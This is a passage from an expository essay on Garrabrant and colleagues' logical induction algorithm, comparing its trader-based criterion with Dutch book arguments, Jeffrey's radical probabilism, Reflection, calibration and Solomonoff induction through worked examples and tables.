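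To see how learning works, suppose X and Y trade in a long series of similar sentences, most of which turn out to be true. Y keeps losing money until its budget forces it to place smaller orders. When its orders have shrunk from 3(0.3 − p) to 0.3 − p, the price of the next sentence is 0.5, and once Y stops trading, the price is 0.7. A trader's money thus plays the same role as a hypothesis's weight in a Bayesian mixture. But X need not represent a hypothesis about the world, or even assign probabilities to most sentences. It could trade solely by comparing the prices of A and not-A.

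With billions of traders, it is hard to say why a particular credence moved. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter paper on the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent". They leave open whether someone could give a more principled account of individual changes.

### Running time and speed of learning

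The algorithm is far too slow to use. Its exact running time depends on the order in which we list the traders and the fractions, which Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify, but the search for prices is slow regardless. For each set of prices it tries, the algorithm has to check every combination of truth values for the sentences in that day's order, and 30 sentences have more than a billion combinations. We could make it faster by admitting only simpler traders, such as those that run in quadratic time, but the resulting credences would reflect fewer patterns.

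A faster computer would not remove a second difficulty, which affects every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations. The credence in each theorem approaches 1, but no program can calculate how long this will take. To see why, suppose that, for any sentence and any margin, a program could name a day after which the credence stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

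1. Search for a proof of the sentence.
2. Search for a margin, and a day later than the one the program named for it, on which the credence is still further from 1 than the margin allows.

We cannot put a computable limit on how long a logical inductor will remain doubtful about a theorem. If we could, we would be able to decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of the sentence and one for a time when its credence is lower than the limit allows for a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its credence approaches some number below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems, so no such limit exists. A low credence today may mean that the sentence is unprovable, or only that the algorithm needs more time.

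### Comparison with the Dutch book standard

The classical standard rules out every Dutch book, but Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can make one just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A bookmaker who knows this can pay $0.10 for a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, buying it from a reasoner who hasn't done the calculation, and he is certain to collect the $1. The reasoner would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from every such bookmaker. Both Hacking, who wrote about the problem in 1967, and Eells called for a weaker standard, and the logical induction criterion is an attempt to supply one.

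| | Classical standard | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Any set of bets | Polynomial-time traders with continuous orders |
| Worlds that count | Those that are logically possible | Those consistent with the connectives and the list so far |
| Period | A single set of bets | An endless series of trades |
| What the reasoner must avoid | Any sure loss, however small | Unlimited possible losses to a trader with limited risk |

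A trader can know more than the reasoner despite the limit on computing time. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, for example, a trader's program can contain that fact and buy shares in the claim until the price rises. The reasoner loses money to this trader but still meets the criterion, because the loss is finite. The criterion therefore doesn't need the usual assumption that the opponent knows no more than the reasoner. To meet it, she only has to stop making the same mistake eventually.

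The criterion is stricter than the classical standard in one respect. Suppose the list will never settle a sentence, but the sentence's price falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share at $0.50, another at $0.25, another at $0.125 and so on, without ever spending more than $1. In worlds where the sentence is true, the trader's gains have no limit. If the sentence is false, the trader loses everything it spent, so this is not a Dutch book. But it still counts as exploitation, so a logical inductor's credence in such a sentence cannot approach 0. The reasoner has accepted an unlimited debt, in worlds that she can never rule out, in return for at most $1. That looks like a bad bargain, though she might reply that nobody will ever make her pay, and it is less obviously irrational than a sure loss.

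Garrabrant and colleagues defend the criterion mainly by showing how much follows from it. They collected properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner uncertain about logic. They designed their method to have only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that it has ten more, including good calibration and a form of trust in its own future credences. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning. But as they acknowledge, many of these properties hold only in the limit, or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

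## How far does logical induction formalise radical probabilism?

Jeffrey's successors used bets to show which changes of belief are still irrational when agents don't have to update by conditioning. If logical induction is a precise form of radical probabilism, as Demski claims, a logical inductor should obey much the same constraints. Garrabrant and colleagues prove theorems that correspond to most of them. Each theorem relies on the idea that some trader could exploit a market that never stopped breaking the constraint.

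### Convergence

A logical inductor's credence in any given sentence approaches a limit. If the sentence's price swung between $0.40 and $0.60 for ever, a trader could exploit the market by buying low and selling high, gaining at least $0.20 a cycle with at most $0.40 at risk.

As described, this trader breaks the rule that orders must change continuously with the price. It can obey the rule by placing a full buy order at $0.40 or less and shrinking it steadily to nothing at $0.45, then increasing its sell order steadily from nothing at $0.55 to full size at $0.60. If it never holds more than one share, it risks at most $0.45 and still gains at least $0.10 a cycle.

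A logical inductor's credences converge, whereas Skyrms and Zabell showed only that a person must be certain that their credences will converge. The woman with the fair coin was certain of this, but her credences did not converge.

The theorem gives no date, and even for the algorithm the limit on swings is very loose. Suppose the gradual trader is number 10 on the algorithm's list and starts trading on day 10. Its copy with a budget of $1 has weight 2^(−11), so it can never win more than 3 × $2,048, or $6,144. If it wins $0.10 a cycle, the price can swing between $0.40 and $0.60 up to 61,440 times. This limit doubles with each later place on the list, and most programs come far later than tenth.

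### Coherence, but only in the limit

The limit beliefs are coherent. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are sufficient for coherence: every theorem has credence 1, every sentence that the theory refutes has credence 0, and whenever the theory proves that A and B are not both true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

Suppose the third condition failed, and the prices settled near $0.30 for A, $0.40 for B and $0.60 for "A or B". A trader could sell one share in A and one in B for a total of $0.70, and buy a share in "A or B" for $0.60. Once the list rules out A and B both being true, the payments on these shares cancel in every remaining world. The trader keeps $0.10 and can do the same every day.

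Jeffrey required credences to be coherent at every time, but a logical inductor's are not. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who has not yet learned how "and" works for two sentences, A and B. She gives "A and B" a credence of 0.12 and B a credence of 0.01. Dividing the first by the second would give A a conditional probability of 12 given B, so their definition caps conditional probabilities at 1.

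Logical induction conflicts more sharply with radical probabilism over credences of 0. Demski says that a radical probabilist may make almost any change except raising a credence from 0. But on any given day, the logical induction algorithm gives credence 0 to all but finitely many sentences, including most theorems, and it later raises many of those credences. These 0s can reasonably be read as placeholders for sentences the algorithm has not reached yet, though a coherent reasoner has no such placeholders because she must give every theorem credence 1 from the start.

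On any given day, a logical inductor's credences satisfy a condition weaker than coherence. Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, so that exactly one of the three sentences saying which it prints on input n is true. As n grows, the sum of the three credences on day n approaches 1, even if the program could not finish running on input n by then. If the sum kept exceeding 1 by some fixed margin, a trader could sell one share of each sentence, wait for the list to settle them, and keep the difference. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the credences in the nth group approaches 3, even if the credences don't indicate which three are true.

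Demski acknowledges the departure and sets it aside as a complication Jeffrey did not try to tackle. The departure is deliberate, because exact coherence would bring back logical omniscience. But it means that logical induction not only drops the three assumptions Jeffrey rejected but also loosens one of the two he kept.

### Expected changes of credence

The martingale property compares a credence with the expected value of a later credence, so the reasoner needs a way to form expectations. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues use the prices of sentences saying that X exceeds various levels. With five levels, the calculation might be:

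| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| X is above 0 | $1.00 |
| X is above 0.2 | $0.90 |
| X is above 0.4 | $0.60 |
| X is above 0.6 | $0.40 |
| X is above 0.8 | $0.10 |
| Average, which is the expectation of X | $0.60 |

On day n, the calculation uses n levels. The result always lies between 0 and 1, even if the reasoner has not yet learned that X has only one value.

The "no expected net update" theorem covers any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write down. It compares the credence in the nth sentence on day n with the expectation, on day n, of the credence in that sentence on a later day f(n). The difference between the two approaches 0 as n grows. The later day can be very distant, such as day 2^n, provided that f(n) can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). A companion theorem, on expected future expectations, gives the same result for the expected value of any quantity between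 0 and 1, such as the output of a program.

The bets that exploited the gambler show why this should be true. Suppose the credence in the nth sentence is 0.42, while the expected later credence is 0.50. A trader buys a share in the sentence for $0.42 and sells, for $0.50, a bundle of shares that together pay the later price. The bundle contains 1/n of a share in each of the sentences "the price on day f(n) will be above 0", "the price on day f(n) will be above 1/n" and so on. On day f(n), the trader sells its original share at that day's price, which covers what it owes on the bundle, so it keeps about $0.08. If gaps of this size kept appearing, the trader could repeat these trades for ever, waiting each time for the list to settle the bundle.

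The trader sells that share before it matters whether the original sentence is true, so nobody has to find out. This avoids Skyrms's assumption about Judgment Day, but the theorem is weaker than his result. It holds only approximately and over a whole sequence, and the expected later credence in a particular sentence can still be quite different from today's.

A more general theorem extends the equality to cases that the reasoner weights unequally, provided that the weights depend continuously on the later prices. If the list will settle a sentence E by the later day, the later price of E will be close to 1 or 0, and the reasoner can use that price as the weight. Her credence in H given E must therefore be close to the later credence in H that she expects if E is true, as long as her credence in E does not shrink towards 0. Logical induction thus has a counterpart to Demski's rule that a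 radical probabilist should obey Bayes in expectation.

### Trust in later credences

Reflection is the stronger principle that today's credence in a sentence, conditional on tomorrow's credence in it being r, must be r. Logical inductors do not satisfy it, and no reasoner could, because of self-referential sentences such as one that is true if and only if the reasoner's credence in it will be below 0.5 tomorrow.

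| Tomorrow's credence | The sentence is | Correct credence today, given tomorrow's | Credence that Reflection requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | True | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.49 | True | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | False | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | False | 0 | 0.80 |

The last two columns differ for every possible credence, including 0 and 1. A coherent reasoner who obeyed Reflection would therefore have to give probability 0 to every credence she might have tomorrow. Skyrms derived Reflection by assuming that a ticket on A will sell tomorrow at her credence r. When A is this sentence, anyone who knows r also knows whether the ticket will pay, so r is the wrong price for it.

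Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker principle, which they call self-trust. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that her later credence in a sentence will be above p, her credence in it now should be at least about p. "Above p" has to be a matter of degree. Each possible later credence gets a weight, which is 0 up to p, rises steadily, and reaches 1 at p + δ, where δ is a small margin. The theorem states that, as n grows,

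expected value of (weight × truth of the sentence) ≥ p × expected weight,

up to an error that approaches 0. Here the truth of the sentence counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

We can check this against the self-referential sentence. If p is 0.5, the sentence is false whenever the weight is above 0, so the left side is 0 and the expected weight must also approach 0. The reasoner must therefore expect her later credence to exceed 0.5 by very little, if at all. This is correct, because that credence will be extremely close to 0.5. If p is 0.4, the weight is almost certainly 1, so the theorem requires a credence of at least 0.4 today, which 0.5 satisfies.

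So the probability a logical inductor gives the sentence is close to 0 if we suppose that its later credence in the sentence is exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 if we suppose only that this credence is extremely close to 0.5. A trader could profit from the difference only by reacting differently to prices of $0.4999999 and $0.50, however fine the distinction became, and the continuity rule prevents this.

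The theorem is also relevant to the pill that rewrites a person's beliefs, because it concerns the credences that the algorithm yields as a matter of mathematics. As Demski points out, a logical inductor need not trust whatever credences its computer produces tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the calculation. Jeffrey had no comparable way to identify which later credences come from the person's own reasoning. An ordinary person still has none, because she cannot write down the algorithm she follows.

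### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the statements to which she gives credence 0.8 are true, and likewise for other credences. If 90 per cent of the sentences a market prices near $0.80 are true, a trader that buys them gains about $0.10 a share on average. Any single purchase may lose money, but the trader can limit its risk by spreading a stake of $1 over a very long run of these sentences and waiting for the list to settle them before staking more.

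The calibration theorem applies to any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write down, provided the theory proves or refutes each one. It concerns the sentences whose credence on their own day lies between any two chosen levels, such as 0.79 and 0.81. Sentences near the edges count only in part, and the total count must be infinite. If the proportion of true sentences in this count approaches a limit, that limit lies between the two levels. If it has no limit, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value between the levels infinitely often.

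In the second case, a reasoner with sensible credences can look very badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a hard-to-compute digit of pi determines whether the sentences in a cluster are all true or all false. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. But the latest cluster always contains about 90 per cent of the sentences so far, so the proportion of true sentences is at least about 90 per cent after a true cluster and at most about 10 per cent after a false one. The reasoner's credences match that proportion only when it happens to pass through a half.

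She does better if she gets feedback in time. Suppose we look only at certain days, spaced so that a fast program can work out whether each day's sentence is true before the next one. Then the difference between her average credence on those days and the proportion of true sentences approaches 0. This holds for any such selection that a fast program can make by looking at the prices. It also rules out improving calibration by giving credence 0.8 to things she is sure of, to make up for other statements at 0.8 that are true too rarely. Someone who could pick out the certain ones would see that her credences in them were too low.

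Conditioning alone does not provide calibration. The woman who thought that the fair coin's probability of heads was either 1/3 or 2/3 is nearly sure of one or the other most of the time. On the many tosses where she gives heads a probability of about 0.67, the coin lands heads half the time. Conditioning cannot correct this, because it only moves credence between her two hypotheses, and both are wrong. A trader with no theory of the coin could compare her prices with the results, sell her tickets on heads on these tosses, and gain about $0.17 a toss on average.

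Demski objects that classical Bayesianism gives no advice on how to choose a prior that will make a Bayesian calibrated. He expects most priors to fail when the truth is not among the hypotheses, though he doesn't claim that Bayesians are never calibrated.

### Where fluid updates come from

Jeffrey's theory allows changes of credence that no new observation explains, but it doesn't specify a mechanism for them, whereas logical induction does so in detail. In the earlier example, trader X ordered 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p and trader Y ordered 3(0.3 − p), so the price was $0.40. Suppose nothing is added to the list overnight, but the algorithm admits a new trader, Z. Z orders 2(0.5 − p) shares because sentences priced near $0.40 have turned out to be true about half the time. The three traders' combined order is now 2.6 − 6p shares, which is zero at about $0.43, so the price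 rises to that level.

Existing traders can also gain influence without any new proof. A trader that buys at $0.40 and sells at $0.60 makes money whether or not the sentence is true, and its larger budget lets it affect the next price more. The gambler who changed her mind by rereading old race records similarly gave more weight to a pattern she had previously ignored.

The algorithm looks for prices that balance all the traders' orders at once, and more than one set of prices may do so. Demski argues that describing this as conditioning on Z's opinion gets the calculation wrong. The algorithm has no earlier credence in a proposition such as "Z will object to this price", and it does not multiply together the effects of different traders. We can describe the change in prices as virtual evidence, but only after the algorithm has found the new prices.

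### Old evidence

Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should be able to learn from old evidence, as Einstein did with the Mercury data. They say Bayesians have difficulty with this because a perfect Bayesian scores every possible hypothesis at all times, so old evidence cannot later raise the probability of any of them. Humans, however, have trouble thinking of good hypotheses and often give a new one credit for explaining what they already knew.

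A logical inductor can give "relativity implies the Mercury data" a credence of 0.2 on one day and nearly 1 on a later day. Van Fraassen objected that such uncertainty about implications contradicts coherence, but logical induction avoids this objection because a logical inductor need not be coherent on any particular day. A trader can exploit the tendency of successful theories to explain old anomalies by buying shares in relativity when the price of the implication rises.

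It is less clear that the theory will get a boost of the right size. When the algorithm admits a new trader, it gives the trader a small fixed weight and ignores any profits the trader would have made by starting earlier. If a new theory enters as a new trader, its past successes therefore do not increase its weight. But a trader that was already active could test new theories against old results and back the best one, and then the old evidence would count. Earman's physics student, who lost confidence in Newton after hearing first about Mercury, is a similar case. Logical induction allows her credence to fall without any new observation, but none of the theorems shows that it should have fallen on that day or by how much. Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of old evidence, and call the case "interesting but unclear".

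### A rule that nobody can run ahead of

Demski's imaginary classical Bayesian raises an objection that seems to apply directly to logical induction. He argues that useful advice about updating has to include a formula, that people can predict what a formula will do, and that a person who can predict her own updates has to make them rigid. The logical induction algorithm is such a formula, since it has no random element and the theory can contain sentences that describe it exactly.

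However, fixing a rule in advance does not let anyone foresee its results. The reasoner can find out tomorrow's credences only by doing tomorrow's calculation, and the traders have far too little computing time to do it for her. Where a fast program can predict a sequence of later credences, she learns to adopt them straight away. The remaining changes are ones she cannot foresee, and the argument for rigidity does not apply to them.

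This supports Demski's reading, but it also shows a difference between the two theories. Skyrms defended the radical probabilist by saying that she need not have an updating rule, whereas a logical inductor always has one and is safe only because calculation takes time.

### Which bookmakers count?

A reader asked Demski which bookmakers a radical probabilist has to be safe from, pointing out that if any computable bookmaker is allowed, a very powerful one could work out how the bettor thinks and exploit anyone who doesn't condition.

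Demski replied that logical induction admits every bookmaker whose strategy runs in polynomial time, even one with no guaranteed profit. He said that if we ignore uncertainty about logic, we should use the traditional standard. Under that standard, the bookmaker must have a guaranteed profit, and he may know the person's present credences but not what will happen or what she will believe later.

The choice of standard affects which theorems hold. The traditional standard requires a guaranteed profit, so it excludes a trader who buys low and sells high. Demski conceded this when a reader pressed him, and referred to Zabell's paper for another proof of convergence, though he had not worked through its details.

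Demski thinks the traditional standard makes no sense once logical uncertainty is involved, because future events and beliefs may be computable from what everyone already knows. If a bookmaker knows the definition of pi but has not calculated its 87,653rd digit, it is hard to say whether he knows how a bet on that digit will turn out. Limiting computing time avoids the question. The traditional standard works well enough for an ordinary horse race.

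In logical induction, whether a pattern of credences counts as irrational depends on how much computing time we allow the bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience. Jeffrey's tradition has no such limit, and someone who wants a single standard of rationality may find it arbitrary.

### More than one radical probabilism

Demski treats logical induction as one of several ways to make radical probabilism precise, and he warns that some of his claims depend on which one we choose. The version that Skyrms and Zabell developed differs from logical induction on almost every point:

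| | Skyrms and Zabell | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Exact every day | Exact in the limit |
| Martingale property | Exact from one day to the next | Approximate, over a sequence of sentences |
| Reflection | Exact for any later credence with positive probability | Weakened to self-trust |
| Convergence | The person is certain of it | It happens |
| Calibration | Demski is not sure | Holds under the conditions above |

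Logical induction rules out some agents that radical probabilism allows, so it is not simply a weaker version of radical probabilism. An agent could start with a logical inductor's limit beliefs and never change them. She would be coherent, her credences would already have converged, and she would rightly expect them to stay the same. She would therefore meet Skyrms's conditions but fail the logical induction criterion.

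To see why, take an endless series of independent sentences that the list will never settle. Each day, a trader adds one more of them, or its negation, to a growing conjunction, choosing whichever makes the conjunction cheaper. Because her credences are coherent and fixed, the price at least halves each day, so on day n it is at most 0.5^n dollars. The trader buys 1.4^n shares that day for at most 0.7^n dollars. It never spends more than $2.34 in total, but its possible gains have no limit, because the conjunction is always true in some world consistent with the list. (This trader ignores the continuity rule, but a more careful version can obey it.) A logical inductor avoids this exploitation because it takes each day's orders into account when setting its prices.

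In other ways the criterion is much more lenient than Jeffrey's standard. It allows absurd prices on any finite number of days, whereas Jeffrey would call the credences on each of those days incoherent.

Two logical inductors can also disagree for ever about a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Each inductor's belief in the sentence converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, but the criterion allows the two limits to differ. For example, one inductor for Peano arithmetic might settle on 0.2 for "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and another on 0.7.

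Demski disagreed with a reader's suggestion that, for a logical inductor, basically any process that satisfies the logical induction criterion is a good reasoning process. Two logical inductors, like any two radical probabilists, need not trust each other. On undecidable sentences, he sees no reason for either to defer to the other, however long the other has run. He claims that enough feedback eventually brings trust on empirical matters, but he relies on an unpublished theorem for this.

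## Which of Solomonoff induction's guarantees does logical induction recover?

Demski claims that logical induction has benefits like those of Solomonoff induction, but Solomonoff's M assigns probabilities to sequences of bits, while a logical inductor assigns them to sentences. To compare the two, Garrabrant and colleagues add new atomic sentences b1, b2, b3 and so on to the language. The axioms don't mention these sentences, so the theory never proves or refutes any of them. If bn means "the nth bit is 1", every finite sequence of bits has a matching sentence. For example, the sentence for 011 is "not-b1 and b2 and b3".

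The limit beliefs, written P∞, then act as a prior over bit sequences. P∞(011) is the credence that a logical inductor approaches in the sentence for 011. The predicted probability that a 1 follows a sequence x is P∞(x1) divided by P∞(x), as with M. Because the limit beliefs are coherent, P∞(x0) and P∞(x1) add up to P∞(x), so the predictions for 0 and 1 add up to exactly 1, whereas M's can add up to less.

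### Minimum credences

The division works only if P∞(x) is above 0. The non-dogmatism theorem guarantees that the limit credence in a sentence is above 0 unless the theory refutes it, and below 1 unless the theory proves it. If the price of an unrefuted sentence fell towards 0, a trader could exploit the market by buying shares in it at ever lower prices.

Bayesians have a similar maxim, Cromwell's rule, which reserves credences of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and truths. A logical inductor can break this rule on any given day, but its credences satisfy it in the limit.

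Non-dogmatism alone does not make P∞ a good predictor. Suppose P∞ treated the bits as independent tosses of a fair coin. It would assign every sequence of n bits a positive credence, 2^(−n), but after a million 1s it would still assign probability 1/2 to the next bit being 1.

A stronger theorem, uniform non-dogmatism, rules this out. If a program can produce an endless list of sentences that can all be true together, given the theory, then there is a positive number ε such that every sentence on the list has a limit credence of at least ε. One such list is "the first bit is 1", "the first two bits are 1" and so on. If ε is 0.001 for this list, the product of the predicted probabilities of successive 1s never falls below 0.001. These probabilities must therefore approach 1, and their shortfalls from 1 add up to at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The same argument works for every sequence that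 a program can print.

To prove the theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues use a family of traders, each with $1 to spend. One of them buys up to 1,000 shares in sentences on the list, but only at prices below $0.001. It risks less than $1, and in a world where every sentence on the list is true it gains more than $999. Others wait for lower prices and could gain more. If no ε worked, every trader in the family would eventually buy all its shares. A single trader could then split $1 among their strategies, putting $0.50 into one that could multiply its stake by 4, $0.25 into one that could multiply it by 16, $0.125 into one that could multiply it by 64, and so on. These stakes could grow to $2, $4, $8 and upward without limit, so this trader would exploit the market.

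The Occam bounds relate the minimum credence in a sentence to its simplicity. The prefix complexity of a sentence A, written κ(A), is the length of the shortest string of input bits that makes a fixed universal machine print A. For some positive constant C,

P∞(A) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(A)), if the theory does not refute A;

P∞(A) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(A)), if the theory does not prove A.

The proof again uses a trader with $1, who spends at most 2^(−κ(A)) dollars on each sentence A, for a total of at most $1. No program can compute κ(A), but the trader can run more inputs for longer and raise its spending limit for A whenever it finds a shorter input that prints A.

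Logical induction's lower bound on credence is 1,024 times as high for a sentence of complexity 20 as for one of complexity 30. But a complicated sentence can still have a high credence. If A is complicated, so is "b1 or A", whose credence must be at least as high as that of b1. The preference for simplicity is therefore weaker than in M, which gives each process ν a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)).

The Occam bounds also don't guarantee that P∞ will learn a simple sequence. A program that prints exactly the first n bits of the sequence has to encode n, which takes about 20 bits for a typical n near a million. This lowers the bound by a factor of about a million, and the bound keeps falling towards 0 as n grows.

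### Domination

The result that connects P∞ with Solomonoff's theory is that P∞ dominates M. For some positive constant c and every finite sequence x,

P∞(x) ≥ c × M(x).

In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a logical inductor as a computable approximation to a probability distribution that dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below.

The proof uses a trader that compares the price of each sequence x with M(x), the probability M gives it. The trader can't compute M(x), but running more programs for longer gives it an estimate that rises towards M(x). It buys when the price is a small fraction of this estimate. Suppose M gives each of 100 sequences of equal length a probability of 0.005, and the market prices each at $0.00005. The trader spends one cent on each sequence and gets 200 shares in it. If the bits begin with any of these sequences,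 the trader collects $200. Since the theory never rules out a sequence of bits, there is always a consistent world in which this happens.

In general, the trader may hold different numbers of shares in many overlapping sequences, so we can't read off its best outcome. Instead, we average its payout over the possible outcomes, weighted by M. Every dollar spent at one-hundredth of M's probability adds at least $100 to this average. M's probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one outcome pays at least the average. If no constant c worked, traders could find sequences priced at a thousandth of M's probability, a millionth, and so on, and their possible gains would be unlimited.

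The traders here run in polynomial time, but they still keep P∞'s probabilities from falling too far below those of any computable predictor, even a very slow one. They have unlimited days, so a trader can do a long calculation a few steps at a time and place its order when it finishes. If the limit credence is too low, the price will still be too low then.

The proofs of Solomonoff's error bounds need only domination, so P∞ inherits them with an extra constant. For any computable measure μ and any sequence x,

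loss of P∞ on x ≤ loss of μ on x + K(μ) + log₂(1/c).

If c were 1/1,024, P∞ could lose 10 bits more than the bound for M allows, and the bound on the expected total of squared errors would rise by ln(1,024)/2, or about 3.5. But the theorem doesn't specify how small c is.

No program can compute P∞, because P∞ learns every computable sequence. If a program could compute P∞, Putnam's argument would give us a computable sequence that P∞ never learns. A computer can, however, run the logical inductor whose credences approach P∞.

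### Where the limit beliefs go beyond M

M does not dominate P∞ in return. For any constant, however large, P∞ gives some sequence more than that constant times the probability M gives it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this one-way relation strict domination and illustrate it with completions of Peano arithmetic.

A completion marks every sentence of arithmetic true or false in a way that is consistent with the axioms. If we number the sentences and write 1 for true and 0 for false, each completion becomes an infinite sequence of bits. No program can print such a sequence, but a program can list the conditions it must meet. For example, the bit for every theorem must be 1, and the bit for "A and B" must be 1 exactly when the bits for A and B are both 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, these conditions can all hold together, so by uniform non-dogmatism P∞ gives positive probability to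 the set of completions, whereas M gives it probability 0.

The proof in the paper's appendix uses a simpler set, whose members we can call separators. If all programs are numbered, a separator is a sequence of bits whose nth bit is 1 if program n prints 1 and stops, and 0 if program n prints 0 and stops. For any other program, such as one that never stops, the bit can be either. A computer can list these requirements by running all the programs in parallel and adding a requirement whenever a program prints 0 or 1 and stops. So P∞ gives positive probability to the set of separators.

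No program can print a separator. If one could, we could write another program that looks up its own bit in the separator and prints the opposite. If its bit were 1, it would print 0, so its bit should have been 0, and a bit of 0 would lead to the same contradiction.

Now suppose that M gave the set of separators a probability of 0.10. We could then compute a separator after all:

1. Choose a length at which the sequences that begin some separator have a total probability under M of at most 0.12. There is such a length, because this total falls towards 0.10 as the sequences get longer. Store these sequences in a program.
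2. To find the nth bit, approximate M from below on longer sequences that extend the stored ones, until the approximation has found a total probability of at least 0.08.
3. Choose whichever value of the nth bit has more of this probability.

If this choice broke a requirement, at least 0.04 of the 0.12 would belong to sequences that cannot be separators. That would leave at most 0.08 for the separators, but they have 0.10. So the choice never breaks a requirement, and the program prints a separator, which no program can do.

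M also gives completions zero probability. A program can turn any completion into a separator by checking, for each program, whether the completion marks "this program prints 1 and stops" as true. So if M gave completions positive probability, it would have to give separators positive probability too.

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude from this that credences about arithmetic may behave badly if we get them by conditioning M on more and more of its axioms. M's probability that all the axioms so far hold shrinks towards 0 as the list grows, so the conditional probabilities become ratios of two numbers approaching 0.

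P∞ can avoid this problem because we can't approximate it from below, whereas we can approximate M that way. A logical inductor's price can rise or fall on the way to its limit. Lacking an approximation from below matters little for predicting the next bit, since we can't approximate M's predictions from below either.

### What holds on a given day

Solomonoff's theory and the results about P∞ both describe uncomputable predictors. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that some properties of the limit carry over to the credences on particular days.

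One of these theorems, preemptive learning, applies to any sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program writes down. If the credence in each sentence will eventually rise to at least some level p, then for large enough n, the credence in the nth sentence is already close to p or above it on day n. The sentences "the first n bits are as follows", for bits printed by a polynomial-time program, form such a sequence. Their limit credences are all at least some positive ε, so for large enough n, the credence in the nth sentence on day n is close to ε or above it.

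A companion theorem, persistence of knowledge, covers sentences whose limit credences follow a pattern that a fast program can write down. When n is large, the credence in the nth sentence is close to the pattern's nth value on day n and stays close on every later day. The pace of one sentence a day matters little. If a fast program can write down the nth sentence, it can also write down sentence number 10n³ + 3, so the theorems also apply when we check that sentence on day n.

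| | M | Limit beliefs | Credences on day n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable sequences | Each keeps a positive probability however long it gets | The same | The same from some day on, if a fast program prints the sequence |
| Preference for simplicity | A weight of about 2^(−K(ν)) on each process ν | A minimum of C × 2^(−κ(A)) for each unrefuted sentence A | No minimum on any particular day |
| Rivals | All computable predictors | All computable predictors | Polynomial-time traders |
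| Extra loss compared with μ | At most K(μ) bits | At most K(μ) + log₂(1/c) bits | No comparable bound |
| Can a program compute it? | No | No | Yes |

Garrabrant and colleagues list "poor convergence bounds" among the drawbacks of their algorithm. Their theorems put no limit on how long convergence takes, and convergence alone does not guarantee that the total error is finite. Errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on approach 0, but their sum grows without limit.

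We can bound the algorithm's total error in one favourable case. Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem a day, and each theorem appears on the list of proved theorems before the next one is due. A trader can start with $1 and put all its money into each day's theorem. If the price is p, its money is multiplied by 1/p. The algorithm limits how much each trader can win, based on the trader's place in its list of traders. For the trader in place k, the amounts by which the prices fall short of 1 after it joins can add up to at most about 0.7k + 2.5, which is about 9.5 for the tenth trader.

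Solomonoff's bound for M on a computable sequence has a similar form, K(μ) ln 2, but it depends on a program's length instead of its place on a list. If the logical induction algorithm lists programs in order of length, about 2^100 of them come before a typical 100-bit program. Its bound is then roughly 10^30, compared with 69 for M. If the proofs arrive slowly, this bound fails too, because the trader's money is tied up in theorems that haven't been proved yet.

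### Digits too far out to compute

Domination applies to sentences that the list never settles. Logical inductors have another kind of guarantee for sentences that the list will settle, and it doesn't require a true hypothesis about how the data arise.

The digits of pi show the difference, provided we choose digits that are hard enough to compute. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a logical inductor eventually predicts the nth digit correctly by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits much further out, at positions given by the Ackermann function. Its first three values are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The nth sentence in their example is "the digit of pi at the nth of these positions is a 7".

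M would learn to predict even these digits almost perfectly, because a short program prints them and M takes every program into account, however slow. A reasoner with limited time cannot use that program, since it will not finish before the predictions are due. She could suppose that the digits are random and that each is a 7 with probability 0.1. That hypothesis gives sensible predictions but is false, because mathematics fixes every digit. She may therefore have no true hypothesis that she can use in time.

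The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies gives conditions under which 0.1 is the right credence. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1 if no fast method can select infinitely many of them that are true more or less often than one time in ten. The method may use the market's prices if it responds to them continuously. If a fast program can write down the sentences, the theory proves or disproves each one, and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 0.1, then a logical inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.1. Its credence in each sentence later goes to 0 or 1.

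Suppose instead that the price kept returning to $0.07. A trader could buy at that price, and about one share in ten would pay $1, for an average gain of $0.03 a share. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Checking whether the list has settled a sentence can be slow, so on day n the trader runs these checks for only a limited number of steps. It treats a share as unsettled until a check finishes, which may delay its purchases but doesn't stop them.

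The trader does not need a theory of where the digits come from. The theorem replaces the assumption of realisability with a condition on what fast methods can detect. It is an open question whether the digits of pi meet that condition, and mathematicians have not even proved that a tenth of the digits are 7s.

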